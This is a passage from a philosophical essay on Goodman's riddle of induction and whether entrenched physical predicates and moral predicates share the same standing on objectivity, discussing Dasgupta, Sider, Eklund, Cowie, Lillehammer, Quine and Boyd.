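"Conducts electricity" avoids these difficulties. Copper conducts because some of its electrons are free to move when there is a voltage across it, and it would do so even if nobody had eyes. The predicate still has gerrymandered rivals. Call a thing a *quonductor* if someone first tests it before 2050 and it conducts, or if nobody tests it before then and it insulates. Every piece of copper tested so far is a quonductor. Goodman would choose between the two predicates by their records of use, but those records don't affect whether copper conducts.

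| Judgment | Does its truth depend on us? | Does its fit depend on us, if Goodman is right? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asparagus is tasty | yes, on the usual view | yes |
| The emerald is green | yes, if colour depends on perceivers | yes |
| The striker is offside | no | yes |
| Copper conducts electricity | no | yes |
| Burning a cat for fun is wrong | disputed | yes |

Goodman's theory gives the same answer all the way down the last column. Realists and subjectivists about morality disagree about the middle one.

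### The line between thinkers and the world

Dasgupta doubts that we can maintain that truth is objective while giving up objectivity about concepts. To call a truth independent of us, we have to draw a line between us and the world, and that line might be a product of our concepts.

Suppose someone looks at a square. The figure's being square seems to have nothing to do with her, but she does have the odd property of *being such that the figure has equal sides and equal angles*. We assign this property to the world and not to her point of view. Another community could assign it to her point of view and conclude that whether the figure is square depends on the observer. Dasgupta argues that if the world doesn't privilege either way of drawing the line, then "independent of us" means only "independent of what we happen to count as us". Alethic objectivity therefore has metaphysical importance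 only if the world privileges at least one distinction, the one between thinkers and everything else.

One might object that a point of view must vary from person to person, whereas if anyone has the odd property, everyone does. Dasgupta answers that this requirement would also rule out dependence on features that all possible thinkers share, a kind of dependence that philosophers in Kant's tradition take seriously. He adds that any restriction we propose will probably just describe where we already draw the line.

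Dasgupta allows that "the striker is offside" is still independent of us, given our ordinary way of drawing the line between thinker and world, but on his view we can no longer say that it describes the world as it is in itself. A subjectivist about morality doesn't need to say that. She can say that wrongness varies with people's approval and that conductivity doesn't, without deciding where a thinker ends and the world begins. Dasgupta could go further, since he thinks that even "true" has rivals. For any set of judgments, there is a truth-like property that exactly those judgments have. But this challenge applies to every subject, including the price of diamonds, so it gives morality no particular support.

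### Why the right concepts would require a norm

Dasgupta's other argument starts from Lewis's *natural* properties, the ones that mark real divisions in the world. Charge is a plausible example. On Lewis's view, these properties account for real resemblances between things and for what things can cause, and there are just enough of them to describe the world completely. Lewis allowed naturalness to come in degrees, so "green" can be more natural than "grue" without being perfectly natural. Sider has developed this view further.

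Realists need to say that some properties are natural and that people *ought* to think in terms of them. Both claims have to hold independently of us. If we should use natural properties only because our lives go better when we do, then creatures whose lives went better with "grue" should use "grue".

Dasgupta imagines such creatures and calls them Gruesters. They call properties like grue *gratural*. We say it is right to think in terms of natural properties, and they say it is *gright* to think in terms of gratural ones. Both claims are true, because "right" applies to concepts of natural properties and "gright" to concepts of gratural ones, whatever anyone's attitudes are. So far, nothing makes our concepts the right ones for everybody. We might add that "right" is the more natural notion, but the Gruesters can answer that "gright" is the more gratural one. We might say that naturalness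 matters because it has some further property, but graturalness will have a corresponding property. According to Dasgupta, this stops only if it is simply a fact that one set of concepts is the set to use, and this fact doesn't consist in any other. Such a fact would be irreducibly normative.

Dasgupta thinks that other accounts of the world's categories face the same problem. David Armstrong held that some properties, though not most, correspond to universals, which are real entities. There may be a universal for green and nothing comparable for grue, which would make the two asymmetrical. Dasgupta compares the universal to an appendage attached to the property of being green, and asks why anyone should prefer to think about properties with appendages.

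If Dasgupta is right, the relation between science and morality changes. Cowie and Rowland report Lillehammer's distinction between companions-in-guilt arguments by analogy and by entailment. The six-step argument works by analogy, since it compares physical and moral predicates on the grounds that both depend on practice. Dasgupta's argument works by entailment. If the concepts of physics are right independently of us, then there is at least one irreducibly normative fact, and so objective science requires objective normativity. Hilary Putnam defended a related connection by appealing to the values that guide scientists.

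The entailment addresses a part of Mackie's argument that the analogy couldn't, his objection to values that would in themselves require something of people. Anyone who believes that every thinker should use the concept of electric charge already accepts such a requirement.

But the requirement is about how to think, so someone can accept that every inquirer should classify particles by charge and still deny that anyone has a duty to avoid cruelty. Even if every thinker ought to have the concept "cruel", this would give people a reason to notice which acts are cruel, as a skilled torturer does. Moral norms don't follow from norms of thought without a further argument. The entailment removes one reason for rejecting moral norms, namely that irreducible normativity is too strange to exist, but leaves any other reasons in place.

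Dasgupta doesn't believe in irreducible normativity, so he concludes that nothing is objective in the full sense. In *Realism and the Absence of Value*, an earlier paper on the same problem, he recommends returning to something like Goodman's picture, in which the world is "a structureless mess" and we supply the categories.

### Sider's defence of objective structure

Sider denies that the existence of "gright" threatens the objectivity of "right". His reply relies on an account of objectivity, which he introduces with an example about cocktails. Some bars serve an "appletini", which is apple liqueur in a V-shaped glass. Suppose English speakers turn out to use "martini" for any alcoholic drink in such a glass. Then an appletini is a martini, and it would still have been one if we had used the word more strictly. Yet this hardly seems an objective matter. According to Sider, this is because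 we could easily have given "martini" a stricter meaning without changing the job the word does, and the sentence "appletinis are martinis" would then have been false.

Sider doesn't think every alternative meaning matters to whether a sentence is objective. Suppose there is exactly one atom of lithium on Mars, and let "lithium-minus" apply to all lithium except that atom. If "lithium" had meant lithium-minus, "There is lithium on Mars" would have been false, but the sentence is still objectively true. Sider disregards lithium-minus because it is much less natural than lithium. On his account, a sentence fails to be objective only if its truth value would change under some other meaning that does the same job and is at least as natural as the actual one.

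Sider then considers the claim that scientists ought to look for laws, by which he means simple generalisations about natural properties. The Gruesters have a notion of "ought" on which scientists ought to look for something else. If the correct account of our "ought" refers to natural properties, then their notion is far less natural than ours, and he can disregard it as he disregarded lithium-minus. He admits that he has no complete account, but he sketches one on which we ought to look for laws because our world contains many of them. On such an account, science still has an objective norm of inquiry, but the norm consists in ordinary facts about laws and properties, so it would not make Mackie's irreducible requirements any less strange.

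A sceptic will ask why naturalness should bear on what counts as objective. Sider answers that he wants to give realists a position from which they can reasonably resist Dasgupta, and that he doesn't need to persuade Dasgupta himself. Andrews (2023), in *Realism and the Value of Explanation*, thinks this leads to a stalemate. He proposes that realists accept it as a brute fact that theories ought to use natural properties. Dasgupta had explained the value of some properties by saying that we prefer them, and Andrews asks in return why theories should use the properties we prefer. The question is fair, but Andrews's own proposal accepts the sort of unexplained norm that Dasgupta says realists are committed to. It therefore keeps the link between objective science and irreducible norms, which Sider's account would break.

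Sider's test also treats moral and physical claims differently. "Grong" is little threat if "wrong" picks out a reasonably natural property, because building a date into the definition makes the property much less natural. But serious moral rivals don't contain dates. Sider considers a community whose word "right" applies to acts that comply with Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. If our word applies to acts that maximise welfare, he thinks the two properties are probably equally natural. Whether our claims about rightness are objective then depends on whether the other community's word has the same role as ours. He doubts that it does, but accepts that some of our moral claims are not objective if it does. Others might still be objective, such as the claim that torturing vast numbers of innocent people for pleasure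 is not right, since this could be true on every acceptable meaning of "right". A realist who adopts this defence should therefore be more confident that "copper conducts electricity" is objective than that any contested moral claim is.

### Whether a rival "right" is possible

One can also resist Dasgupta by denying that "gright" is a real rival to "right". Matti Eklund's book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) started much of the recent debate about this, and he restates the problem in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund, 2026). Two normative concepts are *conflicting alternatives* if they have the same role in people's thinking, such as guiding action, but pick out different properties. Suppose "ought" and "ought*" express conflicting alternatives, and we ought to do one thing but ought* to do another. Adding that we ought to do what we ought to do doesn't help,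 because we also ought* to do what we ought* to do.

Some philosophers reply that a normative concept's role determines which property it picks out. Suppose the Gruesters use "gright" to settle which concepts to think with, as we use "right". Then on this view "gright" means *right*, and one of the two communities is mistaken about which concepts are right. If they don't use "gright" in that way, it doesn't compete with "right". Camil Golub gives an argument of this form about "ought". If it succeeds, the symmetry never arises, so no special fact is needed to break it. The same reasoning would also help a moral realist, because communities that apply "wrong" to different acts would then be disagreeing about a single property.

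Eklund doubts that a word's role in guiding action could by itself determine what the word is true of, and some leading theories rely on other factors, such as what causes people to use the word. Even if every concept with exactly the role of "ought" picked out the same property, another community could have concepts with slightly different roles, and we would still want to ask which set of concepts to use. He also thinks Golub needs to explain why our claims, rather than the other community's, would be true. McPherson's *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity* (2018) argues that letting a concept's role determine what it picks out would not help secure the ambitious kind of realism at stake.

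Eklund calls that ambitious view, on which reality itself favours some ways of acting, *ardent* realism. *Mere* realists hold only that some normative claims are objectively true, which is compatible with there also being objective truths about what we ought* to do. Eklund suggests that once we know both sets of truths, there may be nothing further to find out. Combined with Goodman's theory, mere realism would give physics and morality a modest parity, since both would contain objective truths stated in concepts that the world doesn't single out, much like truths about who is offside. But mere realism about morality assumes that subjectivism is false, and nothing about entrenchment shows that it is.

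Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, accepts mere realism but thinks it leaves more unsettled in ethics than in science. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five, and that we ought* not to. Someone who knows both truths still has to decide what to do, since she can't both kill and refrain. He argues that learning which concept is more natural wouldn't help her, and he borrows an example from Eklund's book. Suppose two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word happens to pick out a more natural property because its members like food that contains a certain chemical element. We wouldn't conclude that this community had better taste.

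The need to choose between concepts also arises outside ethics, since anyone who predicts the colour of an emerald first examined after *t* must choose between "green" and "grue". Looking at the emerald will show whether the prediction was right, but someone who kills the one to save the five can see everything that follows and still not learn whether she should have followed "ought" or "ought*".

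## Whether equal standing raises morality or lowers science

Suppose the parity claim holds despite the difficulties with the earlier steps, so that learned physical predicates are no more mind-independent than learned moral ones. Then, by step 6, either both kinds of predicate are objective or neither is. A defender of morality needs both to be objective, and whether she can show this depends on what sort of companions-in-guilt argument this is and on where the parity came from.

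### Analogy, entailment and absorption

The six-step argument draws an analogy between physical and moral predicates on the grounds that both depend on human practice. In *Companions in guilt*, Lillehammer shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. He imagines someone trying to persuade a doubter that there are "girds", silvery birds that weigh about 500 grams and have gills. Pointing out that some vegetables weigh 500 grams or that some fish are silvery won't help, because neither the weight nor the colour makes girds hard to believe in. The gills do, but pointing out that fish have gills won't help either, because fish live in water and the puzzle is why an animal that spends its life in the air would have gills.

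Dependence on practice may be less troubling in science than in morality. If habit leads us to project "conducts electricity", observation can still show that a prediction made with that predicate was false, so the habit may do little harm. The same dependence could be more worrying for "wrong" if the only check on our moral verdicts is further verdicts. The analogy between science and morality succeeds only if dependence on practice is equally troubling in both.

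The feature is also very common. Renford Bambrough, whose 1979 book Lillehammer examines, argued that even in mathematics and physics people can exchange evidence only because they share certain responses. Lillehammer thinks a series of such parallels could gradually remove the grounds for doubting ethics in particular. But if astrology has the feature too, sharing it is not very reassuring. Astrologers have made predictions from star signs for centuries, so "born under Leo" must be fairly well entrenched. Goodman's rules discard astrological hypotheses that observation has violated, but they do so because of the observations, not the predicate's record.

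An argument by entailment would be stronger than one from parity, because it would show that some moral claims follow from claims we already accept. But "copper conducts electricity" entails nothing about morality, and neither does the fact that people have long projected the predicate "conducts electricity". Dasgupta's argument that objective science requires irreducible norms does use entailment, but those norms are about how to think, not about morality.

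Terence Cuneo's attempt comes closer to ethics. Cowie (2014), in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, reports Cuneo's argument that inquirers often can't tell directly what their evidence supports, so they have to rely on partly moral concepts such as carelessness and dishonesty. This fits well with Goodman's theory, since a chemist who ignores a colleague's figures because he has faked results before is projecting "dishonest". But she only needs to predict that he will fake more results, and she could do that without believing he deserves blame. Cowie notes that an error theorist could accept facts about dishonesty and still deny that they entail facts about right and wrong.

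Lillehammer also describes arguments by "absorption", which place ethics inside a larger and more respectable category. Russ Shafer-Landau argued that ethics is a branch of philosophy and therefore shares the objectivity of philosophical truths. One might similarly argue that "metallic" and "cruel" are both learned predicates and so must have the same standing. Lillehammer's reply to Shafer-Landau applies here. Even if Newton's alchemy and his physics both count as science, this doesn't vindicate the alchemy or discredit the physics. "Learned predicate" is an even broader category, since it covers anything a network uses to sort its inputs.

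### What parity does to a person's confidence

Parity means only that physical predicates are objective if and only if moral ones are, which is consistent with both being objective or neither. Cowie and Rowland make a similar point about mathematics. If moral scepticism would lead to mathematical scepticism, someone who is sure that we have mathematical knowledge will reject moral scepticism, but someone who is sure that moral scepticism is true will become a sceptic about mathematics too.

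A person's earlier opinions can still favour one reading. Suppose a chemist is 95% confident that physical predicates are objective and 40% confident that moral ones are, and treats the two questions as independent. She then learns only that either both kinds are objective or neither is. Her earlier opinions gave a probability of 0.38 to both and 0.03 to neither. Rescaling these to sum to 1 leaves her about 93% confident that both are objective.

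| Which predicates are objective | Before | After learning of the parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both kinds | 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 | 0.38 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 0.93 |
| Only physical | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 | 0 |
| Only moral | 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 | 0 |
| Neither kind | 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 | 0.03 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 0.07 |

Her confidence in objective moral predicates rises from 0.40 to 0.93, while her confidence in objective physical predicates falls from 0.95 to 0.93. On these numbers, the rescue reading is much stronger, because the gain for morality is far larger than the loss for physics.

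The result depends on the chemist's original probabilities. "Both" becomes more probable than "neither" exactly when the two add up to more than 1. If she had been only 2% confident about morality, learning of the parity would have left her 28% confident about each kind of predicate. Her confidence in physics would have fallen sharply, although all she learned about physics was that it was in the same position as ethics.

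### Why the example does not fit

The chemist learned that either both kinds of predicate are objective or neither is, but not why. The reason can affect which conclusion to draw. Suppose a friend tells a traveller that two evening flights will either both leave or both stay on the ground. If she was already confident that one would leave, she should become more confident that the other will too. But if the friend adds that he knows this because the airport has closed, she should expect neither flight to leave.

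The six-step argument derives parity from entrenchment theory. Goodman holds that use makes a category right. If so, no physical category is right independently of us, and physical judgments lack what Dasgupta calls conceptual objectivity. Sider rejects Goodman's view but agrees about what it implies, since he thinks realism loses its "intuitive core" if we ought to project "green" only because it is entrenched. The premises therefore imply that moral and physical predicates are equal only because neither kind is objective in this sense. This leaves the deflationary reading, on which equal standing lowers science rather than raising morality.

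The chemist gave "neither" a probability of 0.03. Since the premises together imply "neither", she can't consistently give them a higher probability than that. So someone whose opinions seemed to favour a rescue must think that this argument for parity almost certainly has a false premise. If she came to accept all the premises, her confidence in both kinds of predicate would drop to zero. If she concluded that at least one premise was false, her confidence in objective moral predicates would rise from 0.40 to 0.41 at most.

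Changing the subject from concepts to truth doesn't restore the rescue, because entrenchment theory doesn't tell us whether moral truth depends on our attitudes.

### Weaker kinds of objectivity

Rescuing objectivity therefore requires a kind that a predicate can have even if we use it only out of habit. This invites a complaint from Richard Joyce, which Lillehammer quotes. If someone doubts that unicorns exist, showing him a live rhinoceros and asking why he accepts one and not the other doesn't answer his doubt. Likewise, if critics of morality were asking for categories that are right independently of us, offering them a kind of objectivity that is easier to find may not answer them.

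Objectivity that is easier to attain may still be worth having. On Goodman's account, a valid induction with the right categories can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. So even a community that projects only its best-entrenched predicates can make mistakes, and further evidence can reveal some of them. Bloomfield (1997) warns against setting the standard too low, since a moral realist has to show more than that moral claims can be true or false. The following table applies three more demanding tests to four predicates.

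| | Conducts electricity | Offside | Funny | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the truth independent of any one person's opinion? | yes | yes | yes, if a culture sets the standard | yes, on most theories |
| Could everyone be mistaken? | yes | yes | doubtful | disputed |
| Can observation correct a judgment without relying on another judgment of the same kind? | yes | yes | partly, by showing whether people laugh | only if wrongness is some observable property |

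"Funny" has a better claim to objectivity than one might expect. Dasgupta points out that one can sensibly say "It makes me laugh, but it's not funny", whereas "It tastes great to me, but it's not tasty" is much harder to make sense of. He suggests that cultural norms help determine what is funny, so one person's laughter doesn't settle the matter.

On most theories, "wrong" passes the test about individual opinion, even if wrongness depends on the attitudes of a whole community. It fails on the simplest theories, such as the theory that calling charity good just expresses the speaker's approval. Whether everyone could be mistaken is more contentious. Realists and constructivists can say that a whole society was wrong about slavery, but someone who thinks that communal disapproval *makes* an act wrong can't say this of a society that approved of slavery.

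The observation test is the hardest for moral predicates to pass. A battery and a bulb can show that a rod doesn't conduct, and a video replay can show that a striker was onside. We could correct a verdict about wrongness in a similar way only if wrongness were some natural property, as it is on Railton's theory. So even by these weaker standards, physical and moral predicates are on a par only if a substantial moral theory is true.

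"Offside" passes every test, although people invented the rule for a game and later changed it. A predicate can therefore be a human artefact and still leave room for error and correction. This is a useful reply to the argument that because moral concepts come from us, one moral opinion is as good as another. But a critic who says only that moral concepts are human artefacts can accept every answer in the table.

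### Cowie's objection to all such arguments

Cowie argues that no companions argument by analogy can succeed, whatever the companion, because a defender of morality needs some reason to accept the companion. If that reason doesn't also support morality, the companion has support that morality lacks, and the two are not on a par. If it does, the defender could have used it to support morality directly, and the companion is redundant.

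His main example is the argument that takes reasons for belief as the companion. Some philosophers argue that it is self-defeating to deny that these reasons exist, because if there were none, nobody could have a reason to believe that there were none. This defence does not extend to moral reasons, because a person who denies that moral reasons exist can still have reasons to believe what she says.

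Cowie compares this with an argument about mathematics. Numbers are abstract and have no effects, which makes some philosophers reluctant to believe in them. Quine and Putnam argued that we should believe in them anyway, because our best science can't do without them. They did not conclude that abstract objects in general are unproblematic, and they accepted that their argument gave no reason to believe in sets that science has no use for.

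The objection also applies to physical predicates. Our use of "conducts electricity" depends on practice, so why count it as objective? A natural answer is that predictions made with it keep succeeding and that engineers use it to build things that work. If "wrong" had a similar record, we could cite that record without comparing "wrong" to a physical predicate. If it has no such record, and it does seem to have few purely predictive uses, then "conducts electricity" has a claim to objectivity that "wrong" lacks.

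If a critic of morality holds that *nothing* that depends on human practice can be objective, a single counterexample from physics refutes him, however special the reasons for accepting it. Cowie considers a similar reply and answers that a special reason to accept some things with a suspicious feature doesn't make the feature less suspicious. Cowie's answer is right if the critic is more cautious and treats dependence on practice as a reason for doubt that other evidence can outweigh. The example of physics can show this critic that the doubt is sometimes outweighed, but it can't provide the evidence needed to outweigh it in ethics.

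The charge of redundancy is less serious than it sounds because, as Lillehammer points out, a comparison can inform people who are not philosophically omniscient. The chemist, for example, hasn't found a direct argument for moral objectivity, though one may exist. Learning about the parity from a reliable source would still change her mind.

However, the weaker rescue risks making the comparison with physics redundant. To decide whether "wrong" allows for universal error, or for correction by observation, we had to examine theories and evidence about wrongness, and the comparison with copper didn't help. Physics can still provide a standard for what to demand of ethics. It is a model of successful inquiry, and if Goodman is right, it has never had categories that are right independently of us. That gives us some reason not to demand such categories of ethics.

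### Campbell's reply

In *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, Campbell (2017) thinks the whole point of a companions argument is to lower the standard in this way and bring our ideas of objectivity "back to earth". He is answering a later version of Cowie's objection, which deals only with reasons for belief and appears in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015).

In that version, a departure board shows the London train leaving at 8:25. Everyone agrees that the board is evidence, in the sense that it makes an 8:25 departure more probable. The question is whether this fact about probability is itself a reason to believe that the train leaves then, whatever one happens to want. If it is, reasons for belief are just facts about probability, and they are not mysterious in the way moral reasons are supposed to be. If it isn't, an error theorist can accept the evidence and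 deny that it gives everyone a reason to believe anything. *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* defends this denial by pointing out that a person may have evidence about trivial truths but no interest in forming beliefs about them.

Campbell answers that it is absurd to say "I have evidence for this, but no reason to believe it". He compares this to G. E. Moore's famous example of someone who asserts something and adds that he doesn't believe it. He argues that someone uninterested in train times may have no reason to *look into* them, but once she has the evidence, she has a reason to believe what it supports. He thinks the idea of evidence without reasons makes sense only if we assume that the world alone fixes what a belief is about, and so what counts as evidence for it.

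He rejects this assumption with an example about tigers. An explorer returns from the jungle and says that all tigers are carnivorous. Later, people discover plant-eating cats on Alpha Centauri that are genetically similar to tigers but have no evolutionary connection with them. Nothing about the explorer when she spoke settled whether these animals would count as tigers. The answer depends partly on what speakers are willing to accept, but they can't extend the word however they like, because they must answer to one another and fit the new case into everything else they believe. Campbell argues that belief differs from a game in this respect. Players who disagree about a rule can split into groups with their own rules, but people who disagree about whether the new cats are tigers still have a common question to settle.

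Goodman could welcome much of this, since it gives speakers a part in drawing the boundaries of a category. But the argument from absurdity only partly applies to projectible predicates. "'Green' is projectible, but I have no reason to project it" sounds absurd because "projectible" means fit for projection. "'Green' is well entrenched, but I have no reason to project it" isn't absurd, since a realist might say it if she thought our ancestors had settled on the wrong predicate. To prove her statement absurd, one would have to show that entrenchment by itself makes a predicate fit for projection, which is what Step 1 claims.

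Even then, the result would do little to answer Mackie's objection about demands. How often people have projected a predicate is an ordinary historical fact, and if projectibility is only this, it is no more mysterious than the probabilities in the departure board example.

### Rejecting the entrenchment premise

If entrenchment theory implies that the categories of physics are not objective, perhaps we should reject the theory rather than accept that conclusion. Cowie and Rowland say that every companions argument needs a "costliness claim", a claim that giving up the companion would be unacceptable. Here the same claim counts against entrenchment theory, the premise that was supposed to establish the parity.

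Deflating the categories of physics would take away less than it may seem to, because it would not make any physical claim false. We would lose the idea that the world itself makes "electric charge" a better concept than its gerrymandered rivals, so that anyone who used a rival would be making a mistake. Dasgupta accepts a loss of this kind. A careful philosopher can therefore hold the deflationary reading, and calling it absurd doesn't refute it.

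Still, a person may reasonably be more confident that any adequate physics needs the category of charge than that past use alone makes a predicate projectible. Goodman's main support for the word "only" in Step 1 was that every rival explanation implicitly relies on custom, and that argument is open to serious doubt. Someone who is more confident about charge should reject the premise about past use and keep her confidence in physics.

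But she can't then use the parity to defend morality, because that defense depends on the premise she has rejected. A realist who wants both physics and morality to be objective would have to find another standard that physical predicates meet, such as fitting the causal structure of the world, and then show that moral predicates meet it too.

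## The realist reply: entrenched predicates track causal structure

Realists answer Goodman by rejecting Step 1. They accept that "green" is well entrenched, but think people kept using it because green things are alike in ways that matter for prediction. On this view, something in the world makes a predicate projectible, and entrenchment is a sign that it is. W. V. Quine gave an early version of this reply, and Richard Boyd developed a fuller one, which he also used to defend moral realism.

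### Quine on similarity

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), Quine asks what tends to confirm an induction, and part of his answer concerns how animals learn. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, so it must already treat the ellipse as more like the circle. Without a standard of similarity that precedes learning, no animal could form a habit, because every new stimulus would resemble the old one equally. Quine concludes that the standard is partly innate.

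For Quine, a kind is a group of things that are similar by such a standard, and a projectible predicate is true of all and only the things of a kind. We expect the next emerald to be green because a green emerald would be more like the ones we have seen than a blue one would. In *Projectibility and Science*, Hatef (2024) calls this entrenchment in cognition, in contrast to Goodman's entrenchment in language.

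Quine relies on natural selection to explain why an innate standard of similarity should fit the world. In a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he says that our sense of similarity is presumably an evolutionary product insofar as it gives us "reasonable success" in our first inductions. He adds that the standard changes as a person matures, and that science eventually develops its own. Early chemists classified elements partly by their colour, for instance, whereas the periodic table uses atomic number, which chemists can compare without judging how alike two samples are. Muhammad Ali Khalidi describes such changes as typical of science. When scientists find that their categories don't correspond to real divisions in nature, he says, they revise them until they do. According to Bengoetxea (2005), Quine even denied that similarity has a legitimate place in mature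 sciences.

Hatef doubts that the innate standard gives realism much support, because natural selection favours whatever helps an animal survive, and useful groupings need not match real divisions in nature. He also cites psychological evidence that our sense of similarity is a poor guide to such divisions. People would rather say that an ellipse is like a circle than that a circle is like an ellipse, although resemblance should be symmetric. The realist therefore has to rely mainly on the later standards of science.

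But science depends on induction, so it seems we need projectible predicates before we can use science to find out which predicates are projectible. Quine was willing to use science to explain how induction works because he didn't think philosophy had to justify induction first. Hatef looks for support in philosophical arguments for scientific realism, the view that successful sciences describe real things and kinds, including unobservable ones. He admits that this would also be circular if those arguments depended on induction.

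### Boyd's argument from background theory

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, offers an argument of this sort, based on how scientists decide which hypotheses to take seriously. It has seven steps:

1. Data give a theory substantial support only if the theory is projectible and the data count against its projectible rivals. The experiments must also guard against any sources of error that projectible theories suggest.
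2. To judge a theory projectible is almost always to judge it plausible in the light of the best-confirmed background theories, including what they say about unobservable things.
3. What those theories say about unobservable things makes a difference. Two sets of background theories could agree about everything observable and still make different new theories plausible, and the new theories would then disagree about what we will observe.
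4. Scientists revise their judgments of projectibility when new data or new ideas change the background theories.
5. So these judgments rest on experience, and they make science more reliable only because the background theories contain knowledge.
6. This knowledge goes beyond what the background theories say about observable things.
7. So the best explanation of how such judgments work is that scientists already have approximately true theories, about unobservable things as well as observable ones.

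Emeralds illustrate the argument. According to mineralogists, an emerald is green because traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal absorb much of the light of other colours. Nothing in this theory makes an emerald's colour depend on when someone first examines it. A mineralogist can therefore dismiss the grue hypothesis as implausible without counting how often anyone has projected "grue". She relies on her beliefs about atoms and light. If those beliefs were badly wrong, it would be surprising that judgments based on them worked so well.

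Boyd thinks that sophisticated empiricists, who doubt that we can know about unobservable things, can accept everything up to the last step. They can treat background theories as records of which inductions have worked, so that a judgment of projectibility is an induction about inductions. Boyd prefers the realist explanation, but the rest of his 1991 paper depends only on claims that both sides accept.

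Their common ground already conflicts with Step 1. If judgments of projectibility depend on the content of background theories, a new predicate can be better than an old one for reasons unrelated to use. This helps explain why "oxygen" was a better invention than "phlogiston", which Goodman had no account of. A chemist could ask which theory fitted better with what she knew about weight, air and combustion. Goodman could reply, correctly, that the predicates of the background theories are themselves well entrenched. But the chemist relies on what those theories claim about the world, and a theory with equally familiar words but different claims would support a different choice.

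### Accommodation

Boyd bases an argument for realism about kinds on a problem that John Locke faced in the seventeenth century. Locke believed that people draw the boundaries between kinds of substance, but that the tiny particles composing a substance cause its behaviour. If people draw the boundary of "gold" arbitrarily, the samples inside it may be made of quite different particles, and we can't learn about some by testing others. Induction works only if the boundary at least roughly follows the structure that causes the behaviour.

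Boyd says that successful induction and explanation always require us to "accommodate our categories to the causal structure of the world", and he calls this accommodation. Empiricists and realists can both accept this claim, although empiricists think causal structure consists of regularities and realists think there is something more behind them.

How far a category must fit the world depends on what people use it for. Geneticists use "gene" to predict and explain, so they can't define it as they please. The definition of "fish fork" can be almost entirely arbitrary, because its main use is in setting tables. The definition of "legally married in New York State" involves both consent, a psychological notion that matters for explanation, and largely arbitrary matters, such as who counts as a properly ordained member of the clergy.

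A kind can fit the world without having a strict definition. Members of a biological species typically share many features of anatomy, physiology and behaviour, but few individuals have them all. The features keep occurring together because of causes such as interbreeding, which spreads genes through a population. Boyd calls such a kind a homeostatic property cluster, "homeostatic" because some mechanism keeps the cluster together. Such kinds have borderline cases. When one species is splitting into two, some populations don't clearly belong to either, and a sharper definition would hide an important fact about evolution. So vague boundaries don't show that people invented a kind.

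The philosopher Ian Hacking had objected that categories for people are different, because classifying people changes them. Someone who learns how others classify her may see herself differently and act accordingly, so the category helps to create what it describes. Boyd accepts that classification can have large effects, but argues that they always come about through ordinary causes, such as what people read, believe and do. He calls this the "metaphysical innocence" of social practices. A historian's categories can't change what happened in the period she studies, and economists can still discover how unemployment affects wages, even if their theories influence employers.

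Boyd's distinction between causing something and making it true by definition matters to the whole dispute about mind-dependence. Cruelty depends on minds, since only creatures with minds can be cruel or suffer from cruelty. It doesn't follow that calling an act cruel makes it cruel. A moral realist like Boyd can therefore accept that moral facts are largely facts about people while denying that our theories or classifications create them.

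### Identical records of success

Suppose *t* is ten years away. Every successful prediction that an emerald would be green has so far also been a successful prediction that it would be grue. If success shows that "green" tracks the causal structure of the world, it seems to show the same about "grue".

Natural selection can't separate the two either. Creatures disposed to expect green emeralds until *t* and blue ones afterwards would have done as well as we have so far. The theory about chromium also has a gerrymandered counterpart, on which chromium makes emeralds green if someone examines them before *t* and blue otherwise. This counterpart fits every observation so far, and anyone who accepted it would find the grue hypothesis plausible and the green one implausible. So Boyd's appeal to background theory replaces the choice between "green" and "grue" with a choice between background theories.

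Realists should concede that success alone can't settle whether "green" or "grue" fits the structure of the world. But their claim is about what makes "green" projectible, which our evidence may not prove. Two maps of an island might agree about the coast sailors have seen and disagree about the other side. The sailors' observations don't show which map is right, but that doesn't mean a map becomes right because more sailors have used it. Similarly, which predicate fits the structure of the world could be a fact about emeralds and light, even though nobody can prove it before *t* to a person who doubts all our projections.

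Realists can also explain how people came to use "green" without supposing that past success favoured it. Pigments in the eye respond to the wavelengths of light coming from an emerald. To sort emeralds by "grue", a creature would need to detect when each stone was first examined and to change its response at *t*. Human eyes seem unable to do either. The connection between green things and our use of "green" is therefore causal, even though the two predicates have identical records of past success.

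This explanation uses ordinary physics, which has a gerrymandered twin of its own. The claim that our eyes will go on responding to wavelengths after *t* is a projection like any other. Realists therefore can't use the explanation to refute someone who accepts the twin theory, but Goodman can't refute that person on neutral grounds either. He never tried to justify induction from outside our practice, so he can't fairly demand that realists do so.

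Goodman's remark that it "does not matter here" why a category became entrenched is reasonable if the task is only to sort hypotheses by the record of use, but not if the question is whether use *makes* a category right. Suppose our ancestors had always projected a version of "grue" with the year 1900 as its date. On Goodman's theory, this would have been the right category in 1899, just before its predictions about newly examined stones began to fail. Realists can say that it was wrong all along, and that its predictions failed because an emerald's colour doesn't depend on when people examine it. Goodman can report the failures and the later change in habits, but his account of right categories omits this explanation.

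Hacking (2007) suggests in *Natural Kinds* that Goodman and the realists may disagree less than they seem to. On his reading, Goodman held only that some kinds are relevant for some purposes and that nothing more general can be said about which. A kind may well be relevant because of a fact about an atom or a farm animal. Someone who accepts this can share Goodman's doubts about a general theory of natural kinds, but can't also say that past use alone makes a category right.

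Realists need to explain a predicate's fit with the world without appealing to projectibility. Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, holds that a kind's naturalness is just its degree of projectibility. If that is correct, saying that "green" is projectible because it names a natural kind explains nothing. Boyd avoids this problem when he can point to a mechanism, such as interbreeding or the absorption of light, that we can describe without mentioning projectibility.

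### Scorzato's appeal to measurement

Another way to reject Step 1 is to find a general rule that selects "green" without mentioning entrenchment or natural kinds. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, proposes that scientists prefer theories with fewer and shorter assumptions. The usual difficulty is that brevity depends on language. One can shorten any theory to "Ξ = 0" by inventing a symbol Ξ that encodes all of its content.

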